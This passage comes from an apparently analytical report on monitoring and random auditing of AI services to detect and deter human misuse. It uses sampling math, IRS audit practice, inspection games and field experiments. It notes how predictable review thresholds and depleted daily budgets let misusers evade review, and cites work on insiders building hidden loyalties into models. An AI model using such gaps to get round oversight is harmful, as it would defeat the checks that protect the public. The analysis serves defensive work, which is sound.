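where α is the share of requests on which the provider cheats, d is the chance that one check recognises cheating, and η is the chance of missing a cheat that the auditor is willing to accept. In Guo and colleagues' example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, a check recognises only 1% of cheating, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it. The answer is log 0.05 ÷ log 0.999, or about 3,000 checks. The total number of requests does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks would do for a service with a million requests a day or a billion.

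With η at 5%, the formula is close to 3 ÷ (α × d), which becomes the rule of three when d is 1. A few thousand random readings would be enough to find misuse on a service of any size if misuse were as common as the cheating that Guo and colleagues consider. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, which is reasonable because the provider's savings are proportional to how often it cheats. But a person planning an attack needs a certain number of good answers, however small a share of the traffic they make up.

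With ten cases of misuse in 10 million interactions, α is one in a million. If reviewers recognise 70% of the misuse they read, the company needs about 4.3 million readings for a 95% chance of finding a single case. If the service grows tenfold and the number of misusers stays the same, α falls to a tenth of its value and the company needs ten times as many readings.

False alarms are another difficulty. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest response in 100,000 would look like cheating, and their auditor would ignore up to three alarms a day. If human reviewers wrongly confirmed one harmless interaction in 10,000, they would end up with about 430 false cases and roughly three real ones from those 4.3 million readings.

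### Catching one person by chance

The earlier formula for the chance of catching someone who sends n harmful queries, 1 − (1 − r)^n, also applies to random audits. If reviewers never make mistakes, r is the audit probability, the chance that a reviewer reads a given interaction.

| Audit probability | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

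If reviewers overlook 30% of the misuse they read, the chance of catching someone across 100 queries falls from 63% to about 50% at the higher audit rate, and from 10% to about 7% at the lower one.

In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's calculation, reviewers who read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries catch 99.4% of people who send 100 harmful queries, while reviewers who read the same number at random catch 10%. Leaving aside any deterrent effect, random reading is therefore a poor substitute for even a weak monitor.

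Random audits can catch misusers the monitor never flags, because every query has the same chance of being read. In the earlier example, the monitor could never catch half of all misusers, so the company caught only about 50%. If it also read 1% of all queries at random, it would catch 63% of that half, raising its overall rate to about 82%. Reading 0.1% would raise the overall rate to only 55%. On a service with 10 million interactions a day, reading 1% would take more than 100 full-time reviewers, so this would be easier on a small biology service than on a general chatbot.

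### Interactions or accounts

Randomly sampling interactions gives quite different results from randomly sampling accounts. For example, a service might have one business customer that sends 100,000 messages a month and 1,000 individuals who send ten each, with reviewers who can read about 1,000 messages.

If reviewers read 1,000 of the 110,000 messages, chosen at random, about 900 will come from the business, and each individual has about a 9% chance of having at least one message read. If the reviewers instead choose 100 accounts at random and read up to ten messages from each, an individual's chance of being sampled is nearly the same, about 10%, but the reviewers see all ten of a sampled person's messages. If only one of the ten reveals what the person is planning, sampling accounts has a 10% chance of finding it, while sampling messages has less than a 1% chance.

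Sampling accounts works badly for the business. Its account has only a 10% chance of selection, and even if it is selected, reviewers read just ten of its 100,000 messages, so they would almost certainly miss one employee misusing the model. Reviewers could sample large accounts more often and read more of their messages.

A sample of messages estimates how much of the traffic is misuse, while a sample of accounts estimates how many customers are misusers. A thousand harmful messages could come from one fraudster or from a thousand people who each tried something once, and these cases would call for very different responses. The rule of three applies to accounts as well. If reviewers check 1,000 accounts thoroughly and find nothing, up to about 0.3% of accounts could still belong to misusers. If they read ten messages from each account, 10,000 would be the wrong sample size to use in the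 formula, because messages from the same account tend to be alike.

### Reading high scores more often

A company can combine ranking and random selection in one sample by giving interactions with higher scores a higher chance of being selected. Every interaction has some chance, and the company knows what it is. When reviewers find a case of misuse, they count it as 1 ÷ (its chance of selection) cases. A case with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100, because on average it stands for 99 others that nobody read.

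In this invented example, the true number of cases is 100:

| Score | Interactions | Chance of selection | Readings | True cases | Cases found | Each counts as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1 in 1 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 1 in 10 | 900 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Low | 90,000 | 1 in 100 | 900 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,800 | 100 | 63 | | 90 |

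Without the weights, 63 cases in 2,800 readings would give an estimate of 2,250 cases in the whole traffic. With them, the estimate is 90. Reviewers found no cases among the low scores here, which will happen about nine times in ten. About one time in ten they will find one, and the estimate will jump to 190. The estimates average out to the correct total, since 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 190 = 100, but a single month's figure could mislead a manager who took it literally.

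Reading 2,800 interactions chosen at random would also give the right answer on average. But reviewers would find only about three cases instead of 63, and the estimate's typical error (standard deviation) would be about 59 cases instead of 35. The weighted sample gives better results on both measures here because the monitor's scores help predict which interactions are cases. If they didn't, the extra readings of high-scoring interactions would be wasted.

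The same method works for measuring a monitor's accuracy. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) applies it to hospital models, where doctors learn the true outcome for only some patients. It selects cases to label using only the model's prediction and a random number. In simulations, weighting the labelled cases could then show how well the model did on all patients.

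### How the US tax authority selects returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, runs both targeted and random audits. Its operational audits mostly target tax returns with high risk scores and look into specific problems. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS trains its main risk score on these random audits alone. This avoids selective labelling, because the training data include many returns that nobody had thought suspicious.

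The research sample is weighted much like the example above. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, describes how the IRS selected 2017 and 2019 returns. The IRS divided returns into 88 groups by income and other characteristics and gave each group its own chance of an audit. For 2019 returns, these chances ranged from 1 in 65,005 to 1 in 202. A computer gave each return a random number between 0 and 1 and selected the return if the number was no higher than its group's chance.

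TIGTA was investigating a news report that the audits might not have been random. The computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, which let a contractor rerun the selection and get the same returns. But the IRS had also cut each year's sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 for lack of resources, and officials had not recorded the new seeds before making the cut. In principle, someone could have chosen a seed that kept a particular taxpayer in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct, but an AI company would do well to record its seeds in advance, since its staff might want to target or spare a customer.

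The IRS's research sample fell from 45,000 tax returns for 2001 to 4,000 for 2018, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The IRS has since begun using AI models to choose the sample. For 2021, the models selected 1,500 returns from the whole population, with every return having a chance of selection, and 2,500 more with a high predicted tax change. IRS officials expect the smaller sample to make the overall estimate less certain. The sample also includes fewer than 500 returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, down from more than 2,500 in the past, so the IRS knows less about that group.

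Even line-by-line audits of tax returns miss things. Research audits for 2014–2016 suggested that individuals underreported $145 billion in tax a year. The IRS then used a statistical method to add what its examiners had probably overlooked, which raised the figure to $278 billion. In a separate pilot, two groups of examiners looked at the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems. GAO points out that if the research examiners generally don't detect a kind of problem, the adjusted estimate won't include it either. By July 2025 the IRS was working with an outside group on a new method, according to GAO. Similarly, an AI company's reviewers could read any number of random interactions and still miss a kind of misuse that none of them would recognise.

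Random audits also take time to produce results. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* notes that the tax gap projections for 2022 still rely on audits of 2014–2016 returns. Reading a conversation takes minutes rather than months, but misuse of AI probably changes much faster than tax evasion, so a sample would go out of date sooner. Staff cuts also reduce the number of audits, and IRS officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warn that this will leave too little data to train new models or retrain old ones reliably.

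### One sample for two purposes

Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, asked whether the tax authority could get both its revenue and its estimate from the same audits. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works roughly like this:

1. A model predicts how much unreported tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The system may set aside some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
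3. It transforms the remaining predictions with an adjustable setting. A high setting favours returns with high predictions, while a low one brings selection closer to pure chance.
4. It groups returns with similar transformed values.
5. For each audit, it draws a group, with better odds for groups with higher values, and then picks a return from that group at random.
6. Once the audits are complete, it weights each result by 1 ÷ (its chance of selection) to estimate underreporting in the whole population.

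They tested it on past research audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, treating these as the whole population. Each year the system could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. They ran every method 20 times. In the table, average error is how far the mean estimate was from the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs.

| Method | Tax found | Average error | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
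|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random 10%, which alone provides the estimate | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, revenue setting | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, accuracy setting | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the taxpayers with the highest predictions found the most tax, but its estimates were consistently wrong. Adaptive Bin Sampling found nearly as much, and its revenue differed from that of the other targeted methods by less than the margin of error. When set to favor accuracy, it found 3.2 times as much tax as purely random audits, though its estimates varied about 1.7 times as much. It also did better than reserving 10% of audits for random selection, because 60 random audits a year are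 too few for a stable estimate. Fewer honest taxpayers were audited needlessly, which is comparable to protecting the privacy of harmless AI users.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work for AI companies. Almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200, so even 600 of them contained plenty of cases to learn from. Six hundred random AI interactions would very likely contain no serious misuse. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary far more than it does for taxes. The approach therefore seems better suited to frequent misuse, such as spam and common scams, than to rare misuse such as bioterrorism.

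Henderson and colleagues limit the jumps in the estimate by setting a minimum chance of selection for every group. In the invented example above, reviewers read one in 100 of the low-scoring interactions. If they saved time by reading one in 10,000, each case they found there would add 10,000 to the estimate, and most months they would find none.

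## When the prospect of an audit deters misuse

Random audits are an inefficient way to catch any one misuser, but they can discourage people from misusing the AI in the first place. How much reviewers must read to deter misuse depends on what users stand to gain and lose, and on what they believe about the audits.

### How likely detection has to be

In his essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from spending their time on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts from crime.

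Suppose a user gains b from misuse if nobody detects it and loses F, the sanction, if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, the user can expect

(1 − p) × b − p × F

This is negative, so misuse doesn't pay on average, when

p > b ÷ (b + F)

If b is 1 and F is 20, the chance of detection must exceed 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the misuse they read, the audit probability must exceed 4.8% ÷ 0.7, or 6.8%.

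These figures apply to the whole attempt. Someone who needs 100 harmful queries faces a 4.8% chance of detection if reviewers read just 0.07% of all queries at random, even if they recognize only 70% of the harmful ones they read. On a service with 10 million interactions a day, seven or eight people could read that share, about 7,000 interactions, at 30 seconds each. Catching most such people through random review would take more than 100 reviewers. Deterrence can therefore require far fewer reviewers than detection, but only against people who need many queries. To have the same 4.8% chance of detecting someone who needs a single answer, reviewers would have to read 6.8% of the traffic, which would take about 700 people.

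In some economic models, offenders keep part of their gain after conviction, according to an overview on FindLaw. That fits AI misuse well, because a company can't take back an answer it has given. If the user keeps the whole gain, the condition becomes p > b ÷ F, which raises the threshold in the example only from 4.8% to 5%. But if F is smaller than b, as when a fraudster who has already made $1,000 risks losing only a $20 subscription, no audit rate is high enough.

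False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they punish people who behaved well. If honest users have a 1% chance of a wrongful sanction, the chance of detection needed to deter misuse in the first example rises from 4.8% to 5.7%.

A company can only partly make up for rare audits with larger penalties, because users have only so much to lose and severe penalties do more damage when reviewers make mistakes. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity. The formula partly explains this, because an offender who is caught loses the gain as well as suffering the penalty. But when F is 20 times b, losing the gain adds little to the penalty, so it can't explain a large gap between the two effects.

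### The inspection game

So far the company's audit rate has been fixed. But a company that finds no misuse may cut its audits, and users may notice. Game theorists study this as the inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

The invented payoffs below assume that reading an account always stops any misuse in time. Each reading lowers the company's payoff by 1, and undetected misuse lowers it by 50.

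| | Company reads the account | Company doesn't read it |
|---|---|---|
| User misuses the model | User −20, company −1 | User +1, company −50 |
| User behaves | User 0, company −1 | User 0, company 0 |

If the company always read the account, the user would behave, and the company could save money by not reading. If it never read the account, the user would misuse the model, and reading would become worthwhile. The only stable outcome is one in which both sides choose at random, with odds that leave the other side indifferent:

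- The user is indifferent when (1 − p) × 1 = p × 20, so the company reads 1 account in 21, or 4.8%.
- The company is indifferent when the cost of reading, 1, equals the expected harm from not reading, q × 50, where q is the chance of misuse. So q is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%.

The second calculation doesn't include the user's penalty. If the penalty rises from 20 to 200, the company reads only 0.5% of accounts, but users in this position still misuse the model 2% of the time. A harsher penalty makes misuse less attractive at first, but the company then has less reason to audit, and it cuts back until misuse is as attractive as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and policing around 1990.

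The misuse rate in this game depends on the company's own costs. Halving the cost of reading an account halves the misuse rate to 1%, so an AI monitor that saves reviewers time would reduce misuse more than a harsher ban would. Misuse also falls as the harm to the company rises. If undetected misuse cost the company 50,000 instead of 50, the misuse rate would be 0.002%. Tsebelis's result is therefore more troubling for spam and small frauds, where a company can be tempted to stop checking accounts, than for bioterrorism.

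### Committing to an audit rate

The result changes if the company can announce an audit rate and keep to it. At a fixed rate of 5%, a user in the example expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20, or −0.05, from misuse, and so has no reason to misuse the AI. The company then spends 0.05 per account on audits. Without the commitment it loses 20 times as much, an average of 1 per account, because it either pays 1 to read the account or bears a 2% chance of losing 50.

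The size of the penalty now matters as well. A company that can read only 3% of accounts deters no one when the penalty F is 20. If it raises F to 40, the audit rate needed for deterrence falls to 2.4%, so reading 3% is enough.

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies this kind of commitment, with hospitals as its main example. The hospital chooses how likely it is to audit each kind of access to patient records and how harshly to punish violations. Employees learn the policy, then pick whichever violation benefits them most. The paper notes that committing first gives the hospital a better result than any Nash equilibrium, an outcome like the one above in which neither side gains by changing course alone. The hospital also doesn't need to keep its policy secret for it to work.

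In their model, harsh penalties harm the hospital even if it never catches anyone, because people work less well in a fearful environment. The maximum penalty is therefore not always the best one. The hospital should raise penalties only while the savings from fewer audits exceed the harm to the working environment.

The audit rate should also differ between kinds of misuse. If F is 20 and one kind of misuse is worth 1 while another is worth 5, deterring them takes audit rates of 4.8% and 20%. With equal traffic in both, spreading the same number of readings evenly would cover about 12% of each, which is more than enough to deter the first kind but too little to deter the second.

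A commitment to random audits is hard to keep. Once users behave, the audits find nothing, and a manager looking for savings has a reason to cut reviewers who read only harmless conversations. The IRS cut its random audits for lack of resources, and an AI company could do the same with far less public notice. The company could make its commitment more believable by publishing how many randomly chosen conversations its reviewers read and letting an outside auditor verify the number.

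### Selection rules that users can predict

If a company reads every interaction that scores above 0.8 and none below, anyone who can stay below that threshold will never be audited, so the penalty doesn't deter them. They may not know the exact threshold, but they can learn something about it from which accounts get banned. If the company also reads a random 0.07% of the remaining interactions, someone who needs 100 queries again has about a 5% chance of detection, however low the monitor scores those queries.

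Rankings can be predictable even when reviewers work through them carefully. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied this using data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patient records about 1.8 million times a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. Reviewers would naturally start with the most serious type of alert and move down the list until time runs out. A dishonest employee who knows this can choose a violation further down the list, which is less likely to be reviewed.

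Yan and colleagues instead calculated a randomised policy. The auditor limits the time spent on each type of alert and checks the types in a random order, with the odds set to minimise what potential violators can gain. They tested the policy on 28 workdays of records with seven types of alert, such as an employee opening a neighbour's file. The fixed ranking by seriousness tended to do very badly, and choosing the order completely at random also did much worse than the calculated policy.

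With a budget of at least 90 audits, the calculated policy deterred every potential violator in the model. Ninety audits would cover less than a quarter of the roughly 420 alerts that the seven types produced on average. The same share of 30,000 alerts would be more than 6,000 audits a day.

The comparison between policies is more useful than the figure of 90. The researchers chose the gains and penalties, and they assumed that violators were fully rational, knew the policy and made only one attempt. Real misusers will often know less, which could make a fixed ranking safer than it looks here. It could also make the calculated policy's carefully set odds less useful, because people can't respond to odds they don't know.

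### When to announce where the checks fall

A company that openly audits at random can still choose whether to reveal which users or topics it is checking. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared deterring speeding drivers with designing school exams. He argued that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find it hard to do the right thing. For students who find learning very hard, this means announcing exactly what the exam will cover.

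The same reasoning applies to a company that can read 10% of its accounts each month. If a 4.8% chance of detection deters users, the company should spread its audits over all accounts and keep the selection secret, because users who knew they had not been selected would be free to misbehave. But if users are deterred only by a 20% chance, secretly auditing 10% of all accounts deters nobody. The company would do better to announce which half of the accounts it will draw that month's audits from. Each account in that half then faces a 20% chance of an audit, which deters misuse there.

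Police do something similar with crackdowns, such as sobriety checkpoints for drivers. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of a police force's best strategy for minimising crime. The drawback for an AI company is that users can often wait. Someone who wants to write scam emails can do it next month, whereas a driver on the way home from a bar usually wants to travel that night. For severe harms, leaving half the accounts unwatched would be unacceptable anyway, so the company would have to pay for a higher audit rate.

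A company can also warn people individually. Since 2018, Vanderbilt staff who open the record of a celebrity or other public figure have seen a warning and then had to give a reason. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that decides in real time whether to tell a user that their access may be investigated. The user can then quit or proceed, and the auditor investigates some cases later.

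For example, suppose a violation is worth 5, the penalty is 20 and the hospital can audit only 10% of suspicious requests. Without warnings, violators expect to gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, so they go ahead. If the hospital instead shows a warning on a random half of these requests and does all its audits within that half, violators who see a warning face a 20% chance of an audit and expect to gain nothing. A slightly higher rate would deter them, so by warning slightly fewer than half, the hospital can prevent about half the violations without doing more audits.

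Violators who see no warning are then safe, so they might keep trying until none appears. Yan and colleagues reply that quitting after a warning is suspicious, and that the hospital can reserve some audits for people who try repeatedly. This requires knowing who the person is, and a chatbot user with several accounts could quit on one and try again on another.

Warnings also drive away some honest users. A biologist who sees a notice about possible investigation may abandon a legitimate question. Yan and colleagues accounted for this effect in their calculations and still found that warnings improved the auditor's expected result on records with more than 26,000 alerts.

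An auditor who divides a daily budget according to how many alerts usually remain that day may have almost nothing left by late evening, which makes that the safest time for a violation. One proposed remedy is to stop lowering the forecast of remaining alerts near the end of the day, so that the auditor spends more slowly. An AI company with a daily review budget would need a similar reserve.

### Which users audits can deter

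The value of b ÷ (b + F) varies greatly from person to person. In the table, the gain from misuse is always 1 and the losses are invented.

| User | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user who can open another account | 0.1 | 91% |
| Verified customer | 20 | 4.8% |
| Employee of an AI company | 100 | 1% |
| Attacker indifferent to punishment | 0 | 100% |

Anonymous users who are banned lose little more than the time it takes to register again, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. More audits would hardly change this. The company has to make new accounts harder to open, most obviously with an identity check, or limit what people can do before they pass one.

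Verified customers can lose access permanently and may face prosecution, so modest audit rates should deter most of them. Thieves who use stolen credentials are harder to deter because the rightful owner faces the sanction. So are employees of business customers, because the AI company can punish only the business, which then has to find and discipline the person. The business will probably try harder if it could lose its access, but an AI company would hesitate to cut off a large bank over one employee.

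Some attackers, such as terrorists who expect to die or hackers whose own government protects them, don't care about punishment. Detection matters to them only if it stops the plan. If they can keep what they have already learned from the model, they won't be deterred even if they are sure to be caught afterwards. The company then has to rely on catching them in time, which requires the higher detection rates discussed in earlier sections.

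Audits might still make such attackers avoid the model, because in Becker's theory people compare an offence with their alternatives. If another method offered 80% of the benefit with no risk of detection, an attacker should prefer it once the chance of detection through the AI service exceeds 20%. The company would have protected its service, but the attack might still go ahead by other means.

### Who audits the staff of AI companies

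Employees are identifiable and have jobs and reputations to lose, and there are far fewer of them than customers. If a 1% chance of detection deters them and reviewers recognise 70% of misuse, a company with 4,000 employees could randomly audit about 57 people's AI use each month. This assumes that any misuse would appear in the month under review.

Staff also have access that customers lack. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might seize control of a country using AI far more capable than any that existed when it was published. Forethought considers senior executives of AI projects the most significant insider threat. These executives might have, or demand, permission to use models without safeguards or to build hidden loyalties into new ones.

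Forethought recommends that companies log internal AI use and review patterns of activity together with the person's role. Companies can't easily ban research that looks suspicious, because someone may need a model without safeguards for a legitimate safety test. They could allow such work by default, log it, and later compare it with the person's official duties. Large projects would need approval from more people and a more detailed review. A random audit could use the same logs to check employees whose work had raised no suspicion.

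The prospect of an audit would probably deter an engineer who was tempted to look up something forbidden. It would do much less to deter an executive trying to take over a country. If success is worth 100 times what the executive would lose by failing, deterrence requires a 99% chance of detection. An executive who can dismiss the reviewers may also expect no sanction at all. It is safer to require several people's approval before anyone in this position can act.

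Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But it expects that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and these are the people audits are most likely to affect.

Adding reviewers doesn't help deter misuse by someone none of them can audit. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models cases where some auditors lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. If nobody may read the chief executive's logs, the chief executive's audit probability is zero, even if the company audits everyone else every week.

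One solution is an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Such teams are standard in listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies could set one up. The team would mainly check the company's controls, for example whether the logs record the relevant interactions and whether anyone responds to alerts. It could also verify that random audits of staff happen and that nobody has removed executives from the audit list.

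An in-house audit team can see confidential systems without sending data outside the company, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An external firm looks more independent but needs access to sensitive information and may know too little about how the company works. Gomez and colleagues find that an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. Staff who move to the team from safety work would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they helped design.

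Reporting to the board works only if the board is independent of the people under review, which can be difficult in a company that its founders still run. Forethought also proposes sharing logs of the most powerful systems with several trusted parties, possibly including outside auditors and government bodies. This makes it harder for one person to suppress a finding, but it gives more people access to sensitive material.

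High-risk areas typically get an internal audit once a year, and Gomez and colleagues reserve unscheduled reviews for incidents and sudden changes. An executive who knows the date of the annual audit can plan around it, so the team should choose at least some dates at random.

### What users believe about the audit rate

How well audits deter people depends on the audit rate they expect, which may differ from the real one. If people believe a company reads no accounts, reading 10% of them will deter few people. A company that reads almost none may still deter many people if they imagine constant surveillance. Some criminologists explain police crackdowns as a "bluff" that makes potential criminals overestimate the risk, according to *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010), the published version of Eeckhout, Persico and Todd's paper.

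A bluff about the chance of detection is likely to stop deterring the people who most need deterring. Suppose a user thinks the chance of detection per attempt is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. After 60 attempts without consequences, they should put the probability of the higher rate at only about 5%. They may also tell others. Honest users don't attempt misuse, so they don't get this evidence and may go on believing in the higher rate and avoiding legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

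An honest announcement can also fail to deter misuse if it gives the wrong number. Few people would worry that a company reads 0.07% of messages. But under the same policy, someone who sends 100 harmful messages has about a 7% chance that a person will read at least one, and about a 5% chance of being detected. A company that wants users to understand their risk should therefore tell them how likely a reviewer is to look at their account over a month or a year. It could also report how many people it sanctioned after random audits, since users can infer little about the chance of human review from a total that includes every automated ban.

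## What experiments on audits in other fields show

The case for deterrence has so far rested on invented numbers and the assumption that users weigh the gains from misuse against the risk of detection. To test whether people respond to that risk, researchers have varied how closely village officials, taxpayers, hospital staff and telephone fundraisers are checked. More checking usually reduced wrongdoing, by 8% to 95%, and the largest reduction came from an email to people whom a monitor had already caught.

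### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages had won their funding but before they started building, Olken announced in 283 of them that auditors would certainly come. He randomised whole subdistricts, partly because officials might behave better if they saw auditors in the next village.

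To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of each finished road, surveyed suppliers about prices and asked villagers what they had earned. They compared the resulting estimate of the road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Olken's team also built several test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

On average, about 24% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about eight percentage points, which implies roughly 28% in villages with the normal audit rate and 20% in those certain to be audited. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken judged that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits.

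A fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and rarely had proof of theft. Prosecutions were also rare, so the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The chance of detection can therefore be far below the chance of an audit. If one audit in ten produced usable evidence, a thief certain to be audited would have only a 10% chance of detection.

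The experiment compared only two audit rates, 4% and 100%, so it gives little guidance on the rates that an AI company could afford. The 7% chance of being read in the earlier example is much closer to the villages' normal audit rate than to the certain audit that reduced theft.

Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. Invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40%, but had little effect on theft overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers had a strong reason to check their own pay. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out, which kept the village government from steering the forms to its supporters. An AI company that lets business customers review their own staff's use should similarly expect customers to notice what costs them money but miss what their managers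 would prefer to hide.

### A warning email to hospital staff

The closest parallel to an AI monitor's flag comes from a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre, which looked for staff who opened the records of patients they were not treating. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees whom the system flagged in the first seven months of 2018. The hospital selected 219 of them to receive an email on the night of the access, while the other 225 received no email. The email told employees that they had been identified as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation.

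| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat incidents | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat incidents with a different patient | 0 | 13 |

The warning reduced the share of employees who reoffended by 95%. The hospital disciplined no one during the trial but disciplined everyone afterwards, including the employees it had not warned. It confirmed that every incident was a real breach.

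The exact figure may be unreliable. The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, but according to the text the hospital chose the warned employees at random, with no explanation of how. The methods section describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another paper. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Even so, these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 40%.

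The trial can't show how much of the email's effect came from fear of detection, because the email corrected two beliefs at once. Some employees may have thought that looking up a relative was allowed, and others may have known the rule but assumed that nobody checked. On an AI service, a reminder of the rules might be enough to stop a student who didn't know that a request was forbidden, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster who already knew.

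Of the 326 repeat incidents, 313 involved the patient whose record the employee had opened the first time. The warning mostly stopped people from going back to the same record, and the evidence that it protected other patients is much weaker. Such warnings may still help against AI misuse, since a person who needs many answers for one project also keeps returning to the same subject.

The speed of the warning probably mattered. Among the employees who weren't warned, 88 of the 326 repeat incidents (27%) happened within ten days of the first, so an email that took ten days to arrive would have been too late to prevent them. AI companies can send an automatic warning within seconds, but a warning that depends on a human reviewer has to wait until the reviewer reaches the case.

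The hospital detected every incident involving the employees who got no email, but many of them carried on because it didn't contact them. An AI company that watches a suspicious account without warning the user, for instance to gather evidence, should likewise expect the misuse to continue. This may be worth accepting in the case of a serious plot, because a warning would also let the plotter know they had been detected.

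The trial tested a warning sent after targeted detection, so it provides little evidence about random audits. The hospital's system flagged the unauthorised accesses as they happened, which made the email credible. A company that reads a small random sample would miss most misusers and couldn't send them such a warning. The trial also included only people who had already broken the rule, so it didn't test whether the prospect of an email deters people from breaking it for the first time.

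The result probably applies best to the staff of AI companies and of their business customers, who have one work login and could lose their jobs. It applies less well to anonymous users, because a warned chatbot user can continue the misuse from a second account while the company counts the warning as successful.

### False pledges in a call centre

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) changed how much checking workers believed was going on, before anyone had confronted the workers. The 768 workers were employees of an American telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

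The workers' pay rose with the number of people who agreed to donate. They reported the pledges themselves, so they could earn more by inventing some. To discourage this, the company called back a share of the supposed donors and penalised workers for false pledges.

The workers learned about these callbacks only when the company challenged a pledge. The company therefore made more callbacks, which gave the researchers a better measure of cheating, and varied how many of the false pledges it reported to the workers. Suppose a worker invents 20 pledges and the company checks five of them. If it reports all five, the worker can infer that the risk of being caught is about 25% per pledge. If it reports only one, the risk appears to be 5%.

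A significant share of the workers cheated more when checks seemed to become rarer, as economic models of deterrence predict, but a substantial share did not respond at all. Workers who felt that the company generally treated them well were less inclined to take advantage of the apparent drop in checking.

This is the best experimental support here for the earlier point that deterrence depends on the audit rate people believe they face. It also suggests that an AI company could measure deterrence by reading the same amount for every user and varying only what it tells them about the reading. The company could then attribute any difference in detected misuse to users' beliefs. If it also changed how much it read, it couldn't tell whether a fall in detected misuse meant less misuse or less reading. The company would also have to avoid lying to customers, for example by telling some of them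 the true rate and telling the others nothing.

Inventing a pledge is a small, frequent and profitable offence, like using an AI model to send spam or write fake reviews. The call-centre result probably applies better to these uses than to attempts to build a weapon, which few people ever make. The workers also got repeated feedback, so they could learn that checking had decreased. A user who loses their account after the first confirmed offence has less chance to learn the audit rate, unless they return or share information with others.

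### Expecting an audit and having had one

Olken measured the effect of expecting an audit, because the village officials knew about it before they spent the money, while the hospital trial measured the effect of having been caught. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish tax experiment that tested both effects in a single sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves letters threatening an audit, with a stated probability of either 50% or 100%.

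Past audits and letters threatening an audit both led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax authority, where evasion was already close to zero. The threat of an audit therefore mattered only where the authority had no independent information. For an AI company, the equivalent of self-reported income is misuse that its monitor can't recognise. People who know that the monitor will catch a certain kind of request already have a reason to avoid it, so random audits add little.

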